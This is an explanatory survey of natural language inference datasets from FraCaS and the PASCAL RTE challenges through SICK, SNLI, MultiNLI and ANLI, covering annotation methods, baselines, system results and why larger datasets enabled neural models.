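# Natural language inference datasets from the PASCAL challenges to SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI: what language models could be trained and tested on

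## What is an inference dataset, and which ones are at issue?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one piece of text follows from another. Its older name is recognising textual entailment (RTE). The premise is the text a system may take as given, and the hypothesis is the statement it must judge. An inference dataset is a collection of such pairs in which people have marked the right answers. Since 2005, researchers have used these datasets to train and compare language-processing systems.

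Most of the datasets use three labels. Take the premise "The ferry to the island left forty minutes late because of fog":

- "A boat departed behind schedule" is an entailment: definitely true, given the premise.
- "Some passengers missed a train" is neutral. It may or may not be true, and nothing in the premise settles it.
- "The ferry left on time" is a contradiction: definitely false, given the premise.

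The shared tests began in 2005, when PASCAL, a European research network, ran the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge. In the *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the challenge's organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, argued that practical programs for question answering, search, summarisation and translation all have to handle the many ways people can express one meaning. For example, to answer "What does Peugeot manufacture?", a program has to recognise that a sentence about a visit to Peugeot's renovated car factory supports the answer "cars".

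Twelve years later, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) gave a different reason to care about NLI. A dialogue or translation system can fail for many reasons, while NLI requires little beyond working out what two sentences mean, so an NLI score should be easier to interpret. This argument assumes that systems do work out what both sentences mean, which later proved doubtful.

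### How strict is "follows from"?

In strict logic, a premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) adopted this definition in *SemEval-2014 Task 1* for the SICK dataset (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge). The PASCAL organisers had used a looser definition, in which a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from the text, given a common understanding of language and common background knowledge.

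The two definitions can give different labels to the same pair. "Travellers had to wait" does not strictly follow from the ferry sentence, because the ferry may have carried only freight, but most readers would infer it. In one real pair from 2005, the text is about a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The organisers conceded that he could in theory have been severely wounded and died in 1994, but they labelled the pair True. A theorem prover that correctly rejected the pair on strict logic would be marked wrong.

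Later rounds kept the looser standard. Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007), in *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, counted very probable inferences as entailments and let annotators assume, for instance, that a country's capital lies in that country. For the 2009 round, Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, required only that a reader would infer the hypothesis to be "most likely true". Background knowledge can help connect a text to a hypothesis, but the text must still support the hypothesis. A sentence about a ferry does not entail "Paris is the capital of France", even though that is true. *6th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2010* (2010), from NIST, the US standards institute that co-organised the challenges from 2008, explicitly forbids validating a hypothesis regardless of the text.

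The large datasets of the following decade mix the two standards. For the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed online workers a photo caption and asked for three more: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The workers were to use only the caption and what they knew about the world. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used similar wording, with "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" or neither as the options. "Definitely" suggests the logical standard and "what you know about the world" suggests the PASCAL one, so the workers, most of whom had no training in logic, had to decide how strictly to judge.

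Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event. Bowman and colleagues pointed out that "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same sinking. If annotators don't assume that the sentences describe the same event, hardly anything short of a sweeping universal claim can contradict anything else. If they always assume it, a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment contradicts one about somebody's lunch. Bowman and colleagues reduced the problem, but did not eliminate it, by having both sentences of a pair describe one photographed scene, so that a reader can take "the dogs" in one to be the dogs in the other.

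The first three PASCAL challenges avoided most of this by using only two labels in their main task, entailment and no entailment. The three-way choice became part of the main task in 2008, with "unknown" where later datasets have "neutral".

### Scores and chance

A dataset usually has three parts. A system learns from the training set. Its developers use the development set to adjust settings and decide when to stop training, and they keep the test set for the final score. The separation matters because a system with enough capacity can memorise its training pairs. One simple classifier that Bowman and colleagues trained on SNLI labelled 99.7% of the training pairs correctly but only 78.2% of the test pairs. They also made sure that no photo caption from their main source appeared in more than one part.

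The PASCAL rounds were too small to divide into training, development and test sets. Most came with a development set and a test set, and participants used the development pairs for any training and tuning. In 2008 the organisers released no development set.

The usual score is accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the system's label matches the gold label, which is the label the dataset counts as correct. In SNLI, the gold label is the one that at least three of five annotators chose. The PASCAL organisers were stricter and discarded pairs on which their annotators disagreed.

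Accuracy means little without a baseline to compare it with. If a test set has *k* equally common labels, random guessing gets 1/*k* of the pairs right on average, which is 50% for two labels and 33.3% for three. If some labels are more common than others, a system can beat 1/*k* by always giving the most common one. More than half the pairs in SICK are neutral, and Marelli and colleagues report 56.7% for a program that always answers "neutral". In the 2009 PASCAL data, half the pairs were entailments, 35% were unknown and 15% were contradictions, so the baseline was 50% even with three labels. An accuracy of 60% would therefore beat the most-common-label baseline by about three points on SICK, ten on the first PASCAL test set, and nearly 26 on SNLI, where Williams and colleagues give 34.3% for the most common label.

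Two-label and three-label scores are not directly comparable either. When neutral and contradiction are merged into "no entailment", confusing one with the other no longer counts as an error, so the same answers always score at least as high on two labels as on three. The best run of 2009 scored 68.33% on three labels and 73.5% on two, with identical answers.

### Four kinds of system

Researchers have tested four kinds of system on these datasets, in roughly the following historical order. Classifiers built on hand-made features came first. A researcher decides what to measure about a pair of sentences, such as how many words they share or how much their lengths differ, and a learning algorithm determines how much weight to give each measurement.

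Recurrent networks with word vectors followed. A word vector is a list of numbers representing a word, learned from large amounts of text so that words with similar uses have similar vectors. The network processes a sentence one vector at a time, updating a running summary, and a final layer predicts the label from the summaries of the two sentences.

A transformer is a network that relates every word of its input directly to the others. Developers pretrain it on huge quantities of unlabelled text, typically by having it predict hidden words, before training it on any inference pairs. They then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on labelled examples of one task. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, from 2018, and its successor RoBERTa.

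Large language models are much bigger transformers, and users usually don't fine-tune them. Instead, they leave the model's weights unchanged and describe the task in its input (prompting), sometimes adding a few solved examples (few-shot prompting).

These systems need very different numbers of labelled pairs. A few hundred can be enough for a system that only has to set the weights on a few hand-made measurements. A recurrent network that must learn from labels how to represent a whole sentence needs far more, and a prompted model may need none.

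### FraCaS, the precursor

Before PASCAL, the nearest thing to an inference dataset was the FraCaS test suite, published in January 1996 by the FraCaS Consortium, a research project on the meaning of sentences. In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, MacCartney later converted it to a machine-readable format and counted 346 problems. Each has one to five premises, and all but four have a question. The usual answers are "yes", "no" and "don't know", which correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral.

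The problems read like exercises from a logic textbook. If some delegates finished the survey on time, then some delegates finished the survey. But if no delegate finished the report on time, it does not follow that no delegate finished the report, since a delegate may have finished it late. Together, the two problems test the rule that dropping a phrase like "on time" keeps a positive sentence true but can make a negative one false. The suite covers grammatical topics this way, with 80 problems on quantifiers such as "every" and "few", 75 on time, 55 on ellipsis, and only 8 on verbs.

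That design suits somebody checking a theory of grammar, but it is no use for training a statistical model, since 346 problems are far too few and the suite has no separate training portion. The consortium's researchers made up the sentences, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a program would handle a news article. Some answers are also hard to score, and MacCartney marked 41 as non-standard, among them "Not many" and "Yes, on one reading". The first reported result on the suite came only in 2007, eleven years after its publication. By then the PASCAL organisers were instead taking their texts from news and from the output of working programs, and they said that variation in wording and syntax concerned them more than subtle points of logic.

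### The datasets from 2005 to 2019

Nine datasets are at issue. Five are the first five rounds of the PASCAL series, whose main task was to judge isolated pairs, as in the other four datasets. ACL Wiki's *Recognizing Textual Entailment* lists further rounds after 2009, up to 2013, but the sixth changed the main task to finding every sentence in a set of documents that entails a given hypothesis. SICK, from 2014, sits between the PASCAL sets and the three large ones, which are SNLI, MultiNLI (the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus of Williams and colleagues) and ANLI (the Adversarial NLI of Nie and colleagues).

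Bentivogli and colleagues give the sizes of all five PASCAL rounds. For those rounds the training column shows the development set.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Test pairs | Source of premises | Who wrote the hypotheses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-1 (2005) | 567 | 800 | News stories and the web | Expert annotators | 2 |
| RTE-2 (2006) | 800 | 800 | Mostly output of working language programs | Expert annotators | 2 |
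| RTE-3 (2007) | 800 | 800 | Output of web-based programs, WikiNews, Wikipedia | Expert annotators | 2 |
| RTE-4 (2008) | none | 1,000 | Texts for information extraction, search, question answering and summarisation | Expert annotators | 3 or 2 |
| RTE-5 (2009) | 600 | 600 | Unedited passages of up to 100 words | Expert annotators | 3 or 2 |
| SICK (2014) | 4,934 | 4,906 | Captions of photos and videos, simplified | Nobody separately: systematic rewriting of captions produced both sentences | 3 |
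| SNLI (2015) | 550,152 | 10,000 | Photo captions | About 2,500 crowd workers | 3 |
| MultiNLI (2017) | 392,702 | 20,000 | Ten genres of spoken and written American English | 387 crowd workers | 3 |
| ANLI (2019) | 162,865 | 3,200 | Wikipedia, then also news, fiction, speech and how-to articles | Crowd workers trying to fool a model | 3 |

Bowman and colleagues put SICK's training set at 4,500 pairs, slightly fewer than its creators reported. The difference hardly matters compared with the size of SNLI, which came out a year after SICK.

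The number of training pairs rose more than a hundredfold between SICK and SNLI, then fell. SNLI has 550,152, MultiNLI has 392,702 and ANLI has 162,865. The jump came from a change in who did the writing. An expert annotator for RTE-5 created and labelled about six pairs an hour, and at that pace all 570,152 pairs in SNLI would have taken about 95,000 hours. Bowman and colleagues instead spread the work over thousands of people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, each writing short sentences about everyday scenes.

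MultiNLI and ANLI were designed for variety and difficulty rather than size. Captions describe what is visible at one moment, so SNLI has little on time, belief or obligation. For MultiNLI, Williams and colleagues collected fewer pairs from a much wider range of English. For ANLI, writers had to find a hypothesis that a trained model mislabelled, which took 5.7 attempts on average. Premises also became longer again, averaging 14.1 words in SNLI and 22.3 in MultiNLI, while the first two rounds of ANLI use passages of 250 to 600 characters. For the third round, Nie and colleagues took some of their material from the long texts of RTE-5.

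Each new dataset added to what developers could train on. SNLI, MultiNLI and ANLI together hold 1,105,719 training pairs, and Nie and colleagues trained models on all three at once, along with a fact-checking dataset converted to the same format. For testing, researchers normally report a separate score on each dataset, so the test pairs don't add up in the same way. ANLI has 3,200 test pairs, fewer than SICK had in 2014.

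## What did the PASCAL challenges test, and how well did systems do?

By 2005, researchers in question answering, search, summarisation, translation and information extraction (pulling facts such as "X bought Y" out of text) had built separate methods for recognising the same meaning in different words. The PASCAL organisers saw two problems with this. Researchers judged a method by how much it improved their application, so nobody could fairly compare an inference method from a question-answering program with one from a summariser. People in one area also often didn't know the methods of another. Researchers studying grammar had less trouble because they shared tasks, such as parsing sentences, that weren't tied to one application.

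The organisers proposed entailment as a common task for testing how systems handle meaning. A question-answering program has to check that a passage entails its answer, and an extraction program that a sentence entails the fact it extracts. A search engine should return documents that entail the statement in the query. A summariser can drop any sentence that the rest of the summary entails. A correct machine translation and a good human one should entail each other.

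The shared task leaves out much of what these applications do. As Giampiccolo and colleagues pointed out, a real question-answering program must also find the passage and work out what sort of answer the question calls for. The task supplies ready-made pairs, so systems only have to judge the inference. The organisers hoped this would eventually produce entailment "engines" that developers could build into any application, as they already did with parsers.

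### How annotators made a pair

The first dataset, RTE-1, had seven parts, each imitating one application. For the question-answering part, annotators took a question, usually from an existing competition, and gave it to TextMap, a question-answering system on the web. They chose a snippet that TextMap offered as containing the answer and used it as the premise. They then combined the question and answer into a statement, which was the hypothesis. For "Who is Ariel Sharon?", the premise was "Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, visited Prague" and the hypothesis was "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister", with the label True.

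For information extraction, annotators started from a relation, such as the killing of civilians, and looked for news sentences in which it might hold. They wrote the relation as a plain sentence, using the names in the text. From "Guerrillas killed a peasant in the city of Flores", they wrote the hypothesis "Guerrillas killed a civilian", which is also True. A program can get the Sharon pair right by checking that nearly every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but this pair requires the information that a peasant is a civilian.

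The same part of the dataset has a premise about Latvia beating Turkey in a football playoff. In one hypothesis, Turkey is defeated by Latvia (True), and in another, Latvia is defeated by Turkey (False). Both contain the same words, so a system cannot tell them apart by counting words.

The other five parts imitated search, reading-comprehension exercises, machine translation, paraphrasing, and the comparison of news articles about the same event. Annotators made half the pairs True and half False, limited the number of very hard ones, and tried to stop shared words from giving away the label. Because the organisers had chosen this mix of pairs themselves, they warned that scores would not predict how well a system would do in any real application. After they threw out disputed pairs, 567 remained for development and 800 for the test.

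### Results of the first challenge

Sixteen groups entered automatic systems. Most scored between 50% and 60%, and the organisers calculated that a run needed more than 53.5% to be distinguishable from chance. Two groups tied for the best score among runs that labelled all 800 pairs, at 58.6%. A blog post from the time, *Text Entailment at AAAI*, described all existing techniques as being at the "flail" stage. Johan Bos and Katja Markert, who had also entered a system, labelled the whole test set by hand and matched the gold labels on 95% of it.

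Some later accounts, including the five-year comparison by Bentivogli and colleagues, give 70% as the best score of 2005, but that run labelled only 19% of the test pairs. It came from a program by Diana Pérez and Enrique Alfonseca that used BLEU, a formula for grading machine translations by the word sequences they share with a human translation. The program computed a BLEU score for each pair and answered True if the score was above a threshold. On the whole test set it got 49.5%, slightly below chance. One of their development pairs shows why. In the premise the Philippine stock index rises by 0.1 percent, and in the hypothesis it drops, but the two sentences share almost all their other words.

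BLEU did much better on the pairs taken from news articles about the same event, scoring 70%. Pérez and Alfonseca submitted those pairs separately. Other systems reached up to 87% on them. The organisers' explanation was that similar-looking sentences in two reports of one story usually do mean the same thing. Some systems scored above chance overall only because of these pairs.

Five groups used logical provers, programs that translate both sentences into formal logic and try to derive the hypothesis from the premise. This helped very little. The prover COGEX, from the Texas company Language Computer Corporation, scored 55.1%. Rada Mihalcea, who didn't enter the competition, got 56.8% from a simple decision tree that used only word overlap. The two groups at 58.6% relied on statistics about which words tend to appear together.

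A theorem prover is poorly suited to this data because a proof needs every step. If the program misparses one clause or lacks the fact that peasants are civilians, the proof fails and gives no measure of how close it came. Word overlap is a crude signal, but it always gives a score.

### How much could grammar settle?

In 2005, Lucy Vanderwende, Deborah Coughlin and Bill Dolan of Microsoft Research, whose paper is in the PASCAL proceedings, contributed an entry produced by people instead of a program. They wanted to know how many test pairs a perfect parser could settle, so two linguists marked each of the 800 pairs as true by syntax, false by syntax, or not decidable by syntax. They also noted where a general-purpose thesaurus would help. They defined syntax broadly, to include working out who did what to whom and what a pronoun refers to within a sentence.

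| | Syntax alone | Syntax and thesaurus |
|---|---|---|
| Settled as true | 78 | 147 |
| Settled as false | 217 | 244 |
| Not settled | 505 | 409 |
| Share settled | 37% | 49% |

The most common pattern, found in about 24% of the data, was a hypothesis that turned a descriptive phrase from the premise into its main clause. For example, a sentence that describes the Alameda Central in passing as "west of the Zocalo" entails that the Alameda Central is west of the Zocalo. Syntax could not settle other pairs, such as one with an announcement of a three-day summit as the premise and the claim that the summit lasts three days as the hypothesis. Readers can easily see that these match, but no general rule of grammar connects them.

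A program that got every pair the linguists could settle right and guessed on the rest would score about 68% with syntax alone and 74% with the thesaurus. Real systems scored 58.6% or below, so they had considerable room to improve even without knowledge of the world. But those two figures are generous estimates of what a program could do. The linguists agreed with each other on only 72% of pairs before they resolved their differences. Nearly three quarters of the pairs they settled by syntax alone were False, often because the two sentences had no structure in common. In one such pair, the premise has an ambulance crew finding a kidnapped baby, and the hypothesis has a baby girl buying an ambulance. Vanderwende and colleagues doubted that a program could reliably detect this lack of shared structure.

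### Four more rounds of pairs

For the second round, described in *The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge* (2006), Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues wanted more realistic examples, so they took most of them from the output of working systems, including mistakes. The number of settings fell from seven to four: question answering, information extraction, search and summarisation. The third round kept those four settings and the total of 1,600 pairs, but about 17% of the test premises were longer, up to a paragraph. Systems averaged 58.7% on the long premises and 61.9% on the short ones.

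In 2008 the challenge moved to the Text Analysis Conference, run by NIST. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, 2008) describes a test set of 1,000 pairs, with more of them for information extraction and search because systems had done worse on those tasks. NIST had tested the new third label in a side task the year before. By 2009 the premises averaged about 100 words, four times as long as in 2005, and the organisers left spelling and grammar mistakes in the source texts uncorrected.

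The table gives two-label accuracy in percent for each year, taken from the overviews and from Bentivogli and colleagues' comparison. The baseline program only counts the words that the premise and hypothesis share, ignoring function words such as "the". It is one of eight variants that Mehdad and Magnini tested.

| Round | Teams | Overlap baseline | Median team | Best full run | Best run's lead over baseline |
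|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE-1 (2005) | 16 | 55.4 | 56.2 | 58.6 | 3.2 |
| RTE-2 (2006) | 23 | 54.4 | 59.0 | 75.4 | 21.0 |
| RTE-3 (2007) | 26 | 62.4 | 61.8 | 80.4 | 18.0 |
| RTE-4 (2008) | 26 | 56.6 | 58.3 | 74.6 | 18.0 |
| RTE-5 (2009) | 20 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 73.5 | 16.0 |

The pairs changed every year, so the raw scores aren't comparable, although the best score seems to climb for three years and then fall back. The baseline is a rough guide to how easy each test was. In 2006 it dropped by a point while the best score rose by almost 17, so that improvement was real. In 2007 the baseline rose by eight points and the best score by five. The 2007 data was easier for any method that counted words. In the test set, hypotheses shared on average 70% of their words with the premise when the label was entailment and 56% when it was not, a gap of 14 points, compared with under five in 2005. More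 than half of the 2007 teams scored below the baseline.

From 2008 on, contradictions made word overlap a less useful sign of entailment, because a hypothesis that contradicts a premise usually has to talk about the same things in the same words. In one 2008 pair, the premise describes British Airways as Europe's third-largest airline and reports its merger talks with the Spanish airline Iberia, while the hypothesis gives that rank to Iberia. Contradictory pairs in the 2008 test had an average word overlap of 68%, compared with 69% for entailments, and in 2009 they had slightly more overlap than entailments.

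Systems scored poorly on the three-label task. The best run reached 68.5% accuracy in 2008 and 68.3% in 2009, but the average run got 50.7% and 52.9%, barely above the 50% a system would get by always answering "entailment".

Systems also did far better in some application settings than in others, year after year, which weakened the hope that one task could stand in for several applications. In 2007 they averaged 71% on pairs from question answering and 52% on pairs from information extraction, and in 2009 information extraction was again the hardest, at 53%. One likely reason is that extraction hypotheses reuse names and events from the premise whether or not the relation holds. For example, a 2008 premise describes an admiral who was in charge of the Russian navy during the Kursk submarine disaster, and the hypothesis is that he caused it. Giampiccolo and colleagues called for more work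 on the differences between settings, which they thought could lead to better systems.

### What the winning systems used

Language Computer Corporation, whose prover had scored 55.1% in 2005, had the best two-label run in 2006, 2007 and 2008. Its 2006 system, GROUNDHOG, was a classifier that combined the output of many language-processing tools with paraphrases collected from the web. Its developers trained it on 200,000 examples of entailment extracted from newswire, according to the VideoLectures abstract of *Recognizing Textual Entailment with LCC's GROUNDHOG System* (2007). That is 250 times as many examples as the organisers had supplied, though the extra data may not explain the system's success.

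*A Discourse Commitment-Based Framework for Recognizing Textual Entailment* (Hickl and Bensley, 2007) describes a system that first broke each premise into all the simple statements its writer was committed to. The system produced about thirty statements from one sentence about a ship named for Harriet Lane, a niece of President James Buchanan and hostess at the White House. They included "Harriet Lane was the niece of a President" and "Harriet Lane served at the White House".

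The program matched each statement in the hypothesis, word by word, with the closest statement from the premise, and used a decision tree to predict whether the premise's statement entailed the hypothesis's. It then checked whether anything else in the premise contradicted the hypothesis. "Harriet Lane worked at the White House" passes because one of the thirty statements supports it. "Harriet Lane owned a Revenue Cutter" (a type of ship) fails, although the premise mentions both Lane and the ship. The program got 90% of the question-answering pairs right but only 67.5% of the information-extraction pairs.

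Giampiccolo and colleagues, in the 2007 overview, gave Hickl and Bensley's "large corpus of entailment examples" as an instance of the resources that made the difference. That is mostly wrong. Hickl and Bensley trained the official classifier on the 800 development pairs and nothing else. After the deadline they retrained it on larger collections:

| Training pairs | Accuracy on the RTE-3 test |
|---|---|
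| 800 | 80.38% |
| 10,000 | 81.50% |
| 25,000 | 82.25% |
| 50,000 | 81.25% |
| 100,000 | 80.50% |

The largest of these gains amounts to fifteen test pairs, and it had disappeared by 100,000 training pairs. The big collection did play a small part in the official run, where one word-matching feature used counts from 100,000 pairs. Hickl and Bensley suspected that splitting the premise into simple statements already gave their system the benefit that earlier systems got from extra examples.

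Logic-based systems had also improved. Tatu and Moldovan (2007), in *COGEX at RTE3*, came second with 72.25%, using a new version of the 2005 prover and many axioms about the world. The gain since 2005 was about 17 points, more than twice the rise in the baseline, so easier data can't explain all of it. Bensley and Hickl's *Application of LCC's GROUNDHOG System for RTE-4* (2008) described a chain of lightweight, largely statistical components that again extracted commitments, aligned words and classified the result. The UAIC team, which had used Wikipedia for background knowledge the year before, won both versions of the task in 2009.

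In 2009 the organisers asked every team to rerun its system without each of its knowledge resources in turn, to see which ones helped. Nineteen of these tests removed WordNet, a large database of English words and the relations between them, which was the most popular resource in the series. Removing it hurt nine systems, made no difference to three, and improved seven. The biggest loss was about four points. Because each team used WordNet in its own way, the results are weak evidence about the value of WordNet itself, but they suggest that most teams had not found a reliable way to use it.

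*What Knowledge is Needed to Solve the RTE5 Textual Entailment Challenge* (2018), a note Clark wrote in 2010, works through about 20 of the 2009 pairs to see what a reasoner would have to know. Clark conceded that knowledge-heavy methods had not had much success in the challenges, but argued that an intelligent system should be expected to have such knowledge. COGEX is a partial exception to that lack of success. The 2005 linguists' count supports Clark's argument, since even a perfect parser with a thesaurus would have left half the pairs unsettled.

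### From pairs to whole documents

Annotators who write a pair by hand remove references to anything outside it, but real sentences are full of such references. In 2009 the organisers tried a side task in which systems had to search a set of news articles for every sentence that entailed a given hypothesis. Eight teams entered, and none beat a plain search engine that returned its top ten sentences.

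In 2010, the main task became finding sentences that entail a given hypothesis, as Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues describe in *The Sixth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*. For each of 243 test hypotheses, the search engine Lucene selected up to 100 candidate sentences from ten articles, and systems had to identify the ones that entailed the hypothesis. For example, a sentence about the seizure of "the 28-year-old reporter" counts as entailing "Jill Carroll was seized by gunmen", because the rest of the article makes clear who the reporter is.

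Only 945 of the 19,972 candidate judgments were entailments, so a program that always answered no would have been about 95% accurate without finding any entailments. The organisers therefore scored systems on precision (*P*, the share of returned sentences that entail the hypothesis) and recall (*R*, the share of entailing sentences that the system returned). The F-measure combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high.

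The best of 18 teams had a precision of 68.6% and a recall of 36.9%, for an F-measure of 48.0. A baseline that returned Lucene's top five sentences scored 34.6. The following year's challenge had 13 teams and 269 test hypotheses. Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues reported in *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* that the best score was again 48.0, against a baseline of 37.4. The typical team had improved, but the best systems still missed about half the entailing sentences, and about half of the sentences they returned were wrong.

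The seventh round also had two side tasks that were closer to the applications the organisers had started from. In the first, systems decided whether a statement was new to someone who had already read ten earlier articles, as a program must when it updates a news summary. The best F-measure was 91.0, against 78.5 for calling everything new. In the second, which only two teams entered, systems checked facts that extraction programs had pulled out of documents. The best score was 19.0, against 12.1 for accepting every fact.

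In 2013, the organisers merged the eighth and last round with a task on marking students' answers to science questions. Each program received a question, a reference answer and a student's answer. Marking became an inference problem because a student's answer was treated as correct if it entailed the reference answer. The three-label version separated correct answers from answers that contradicted the reference answer and answers that were wrong in some other way.

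### What the development pairs could teach

The PASCAL organisers released the 2005 development set for "any system tuning needed", and most teams used it that way. Pérez and Alfonseca used all 567 pairs to choose a single number, the BLEU score above which their program would answer True. Milen Kouylekov and Bernardo Magnini, whose system counted the edits needed to turn one sentence's grammatical tree into the other's, also used the set to choose a threshold. Even Hickl and Bensley's much more elaborate system used its 800 pairs only to learn a decision tree over hand-made features, choose which features to keep, and set weights for aligning words.

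All the linguistic information the systems used came from outside the challenge data, including parsers trained on other collections, WordNet, lists of paraphrases and the web. The 2005 rules allowed this, and teams could even gather synonyms automatically for words in the test set, provided the method was general. In 2008 the organisers released no development set and expected teams to use the 2007 pairs, which were very similar to the new ones.

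The RTE-1 development set averages 35 words a pair and comes to about 20,000 words in total. That is enough to decide how much word overlap should count as entailment. But a program with no other source of English couldn't learn from it that a peasant is a civilian, because most English words never occur in it.

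## What could be trained on SNLI that could not be trained before?

Bowman and colleagues wanted SNLI to be large enough for a program to learn facts, such as that a peasant is a civilian, from the labelled pairs themselves. They were thinking mainly of neural networks, which have hundreds of thousands of parameters or more and had never been competitive on the PASCAL data.

### Collecting the pairs

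The premises came from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photographs. Crowd workers on an earlier project wrote the captions for pictures they had not taken, so they had to describe what each picture showed. These literal descriptions make better premises than a title the photographer might have chosen, such as "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula".

Each worker on Mechanical Turk got one caption, without the photo, and three empty boxes, one for each label. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave these model answers:

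- Definitely true: "There are animals outdoors."
- Possibly true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- Definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Bowman and colleagues withheld the photos from workers so that anyone could recover the label from the two sentences alone. They asked workers for one sentence per label, which kept the three labels almost equally common. They set no minimum length and accepted phrases as well as full sentences, and workers wrote short hypotheses, averaging 8.3 words. An FAQ told workers not to reuse one sentence for many captions, which a few had done.

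Annotators for the PASCAL challenges put a pair together and then judged it, whereas SNLI workers were given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. This made the method cheap because each sentence was already labelled, but it also let workers fall into habits of wording that give the label away.

Bowman and colleagues then checked 56,951 pairs, about a tenth of the total, by having four more workers label each one. Each checked pair then had five labels, including the writer's own, and at least three of the five matched for 98% of these pairs. Some workers in an early batch had guessed at random, so Bowman and colleagues deleted those answers and restricted the job to about 30 people they trusted. The checked pairs include all 20,000 in the development and test sets, where a wrong label counts against a system that gets the pair right. The other 37,000 or so are in the training set, where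 the remaining 93% of pairs have only the label their writer was aiming for.

### One photograph, one event

Captions also helped with coreference, which is whether two expressions refer to the same thing, as with the boats that sank in the Pacific and the Atlantic. Entailment can depend on coreference too. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" if the city is New York, and otherwise the pair is neutral.

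Many contradictions in SICK also hold only if both sentences are about the same individual. Beltagy, Roller and colleagues noticed this while translating sentences into logic for *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (2015). In strict logic, "An ogre does not snore" and "An ogre snores" can both be true, since there may be two ogres. Their program needed an extra rule that treated the two as the same ogre before it could detect the contradiction.

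When both sentences describe the same photograph, it is natural to treat them as being about the same things and events. If the caption describes a dog lying in the grass, a worker can assume that the dog is the main subject of the photograph and probably the only dog, so a sentence saying that the dog is running contradicts the caption. Similarly, two captions of the same photograph contradict each other if they place a sinking boat in different oceans.

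The assumption leads to some labels that look odd to a reader who is not thinking of a photo. One SNLI premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis is "A man is driving down a lonely road". All five annotators chose contradiction. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* that the pair would probably be neutral for anyone who did not assume that both sentences describe the same road.

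A model trained on such labels learns the assumption too, which matters when somebody uses it to check claims against whatever text a search engine returns. Chen and colleagues tested this with claims paired with Wikipedia sentences that mostly concerned something else. They labelled the pairs themselves, and 1,008 had a clear label, including 905 neutral pairs and only 66 contradictions. They then fine-tuned T5-large, a pretrained transformer, on SNLI alone. From the precision and recall they report, the model called about 740 of the 1,008 pairs contradictions, and only 62 of those were. The test is deliberately hard, because they chose pairs that another inference model had already labelled entailment or contradiction. But T5-large recognised 67% of the neutral pairs when trained on ANLI alone, compared with 22% when trained on SNLI alone.

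### The first scores

Bowman and colleagues first tested two existing programs from the Excitement Open Platform, a toolkit for entailment research. One counts the edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, and the other is a classifier that can draw on WordNet and similar resources. On the two-label version of SNLI, the edit counter got 71.9% and the best version of the classifier got 75.0%. Always answering "no entailment" got 66%. On RTE-3, the same two programs got 61.9% and 63.6%. Programs of this kind have few weights to learn, so extra training pairs could not improve them much.

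Next came a classifier of their own with six types of feature. Three were general measurements, of the kind the PASCAL teams had used: a BLEU score, the difference in length, and the share of words in common. The other three were about particular words:

- every word and two-word sequence in the hypothesis
- every pairing of a premise word with a hypothesis word of the same part of speech
- every pairing of a two-word sequence from the premise with one from the hypothesis, provided their second words have the same part of speech

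With all six types, the classifier got 78.2% of the test pairs right on the three-label task. Without the last type it got 71.6%. With the three general measurements alone it got 50.4%, and it did just as badly on the pairs it had trained on (49.4%), so more examples would not have helped. The features about particular words added only 8 points on the much smaller SICK, compared with 28 on SNLI.

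The third experiment used neural networks. Each network turned the premise and the hypothesis separately into 100 numbers each, and a small classifier predicted the label from the 200 numbers. The simplest version added up the word vectors and scored 75.3%. A plain recurrent network scored 72.2%. The best was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with a separate memory and learned gates that control what enters it, what stays and what comes out. It scored 77.6%, within a point of the hand-built classifier. This was the first time a general-purpose network had come close to such a classifier on this task.

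### Why these methods need so many pairs

Bowman and colleagues also trained the systems on samples of different sizes and plotted the accuracy of each. They were struck that the word-pair classifier had already overtaken the one using general measurements with only 100 training pairs. Its highest-weighted features at that point included "playing" in the premise with "outside" in the hypothesis, since most photographed scenes are outdoors, and "a banana" with "person eating". A few reliable pairings like these improve accuracy whenever they appear.

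Most pairings are rare, though. SNLI contains 37,026 different words, so a premise word and a hypothesis word can combine in about 1.4 billion ways. Requiring both words to have the same part of speech reduces that number, but it is still enormous. A typical example, with 14 words in one sentence and 8 in the other, contains at most about 115 of these pairings. Eight hundred examples of that length would contain fewer than 100,000, many of them repeats of common words, while SNLI's training set contains roughly 60 million. The classifier can only learn a weight for a pairing that occurs in its training data, so a larger training set gives it more pairings to use.

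A neural network needs data for a different reason. It starts from pretrained word vectors, so it can treat two words as similar even if they never appear together in the labelled pairs. But it has to learn from the labels how to combine those vectors into the meaning of a sentence and how the meanings of two sentences relate. The LSTM alone had about 221,000 weights to learn, not counting the word vectors.

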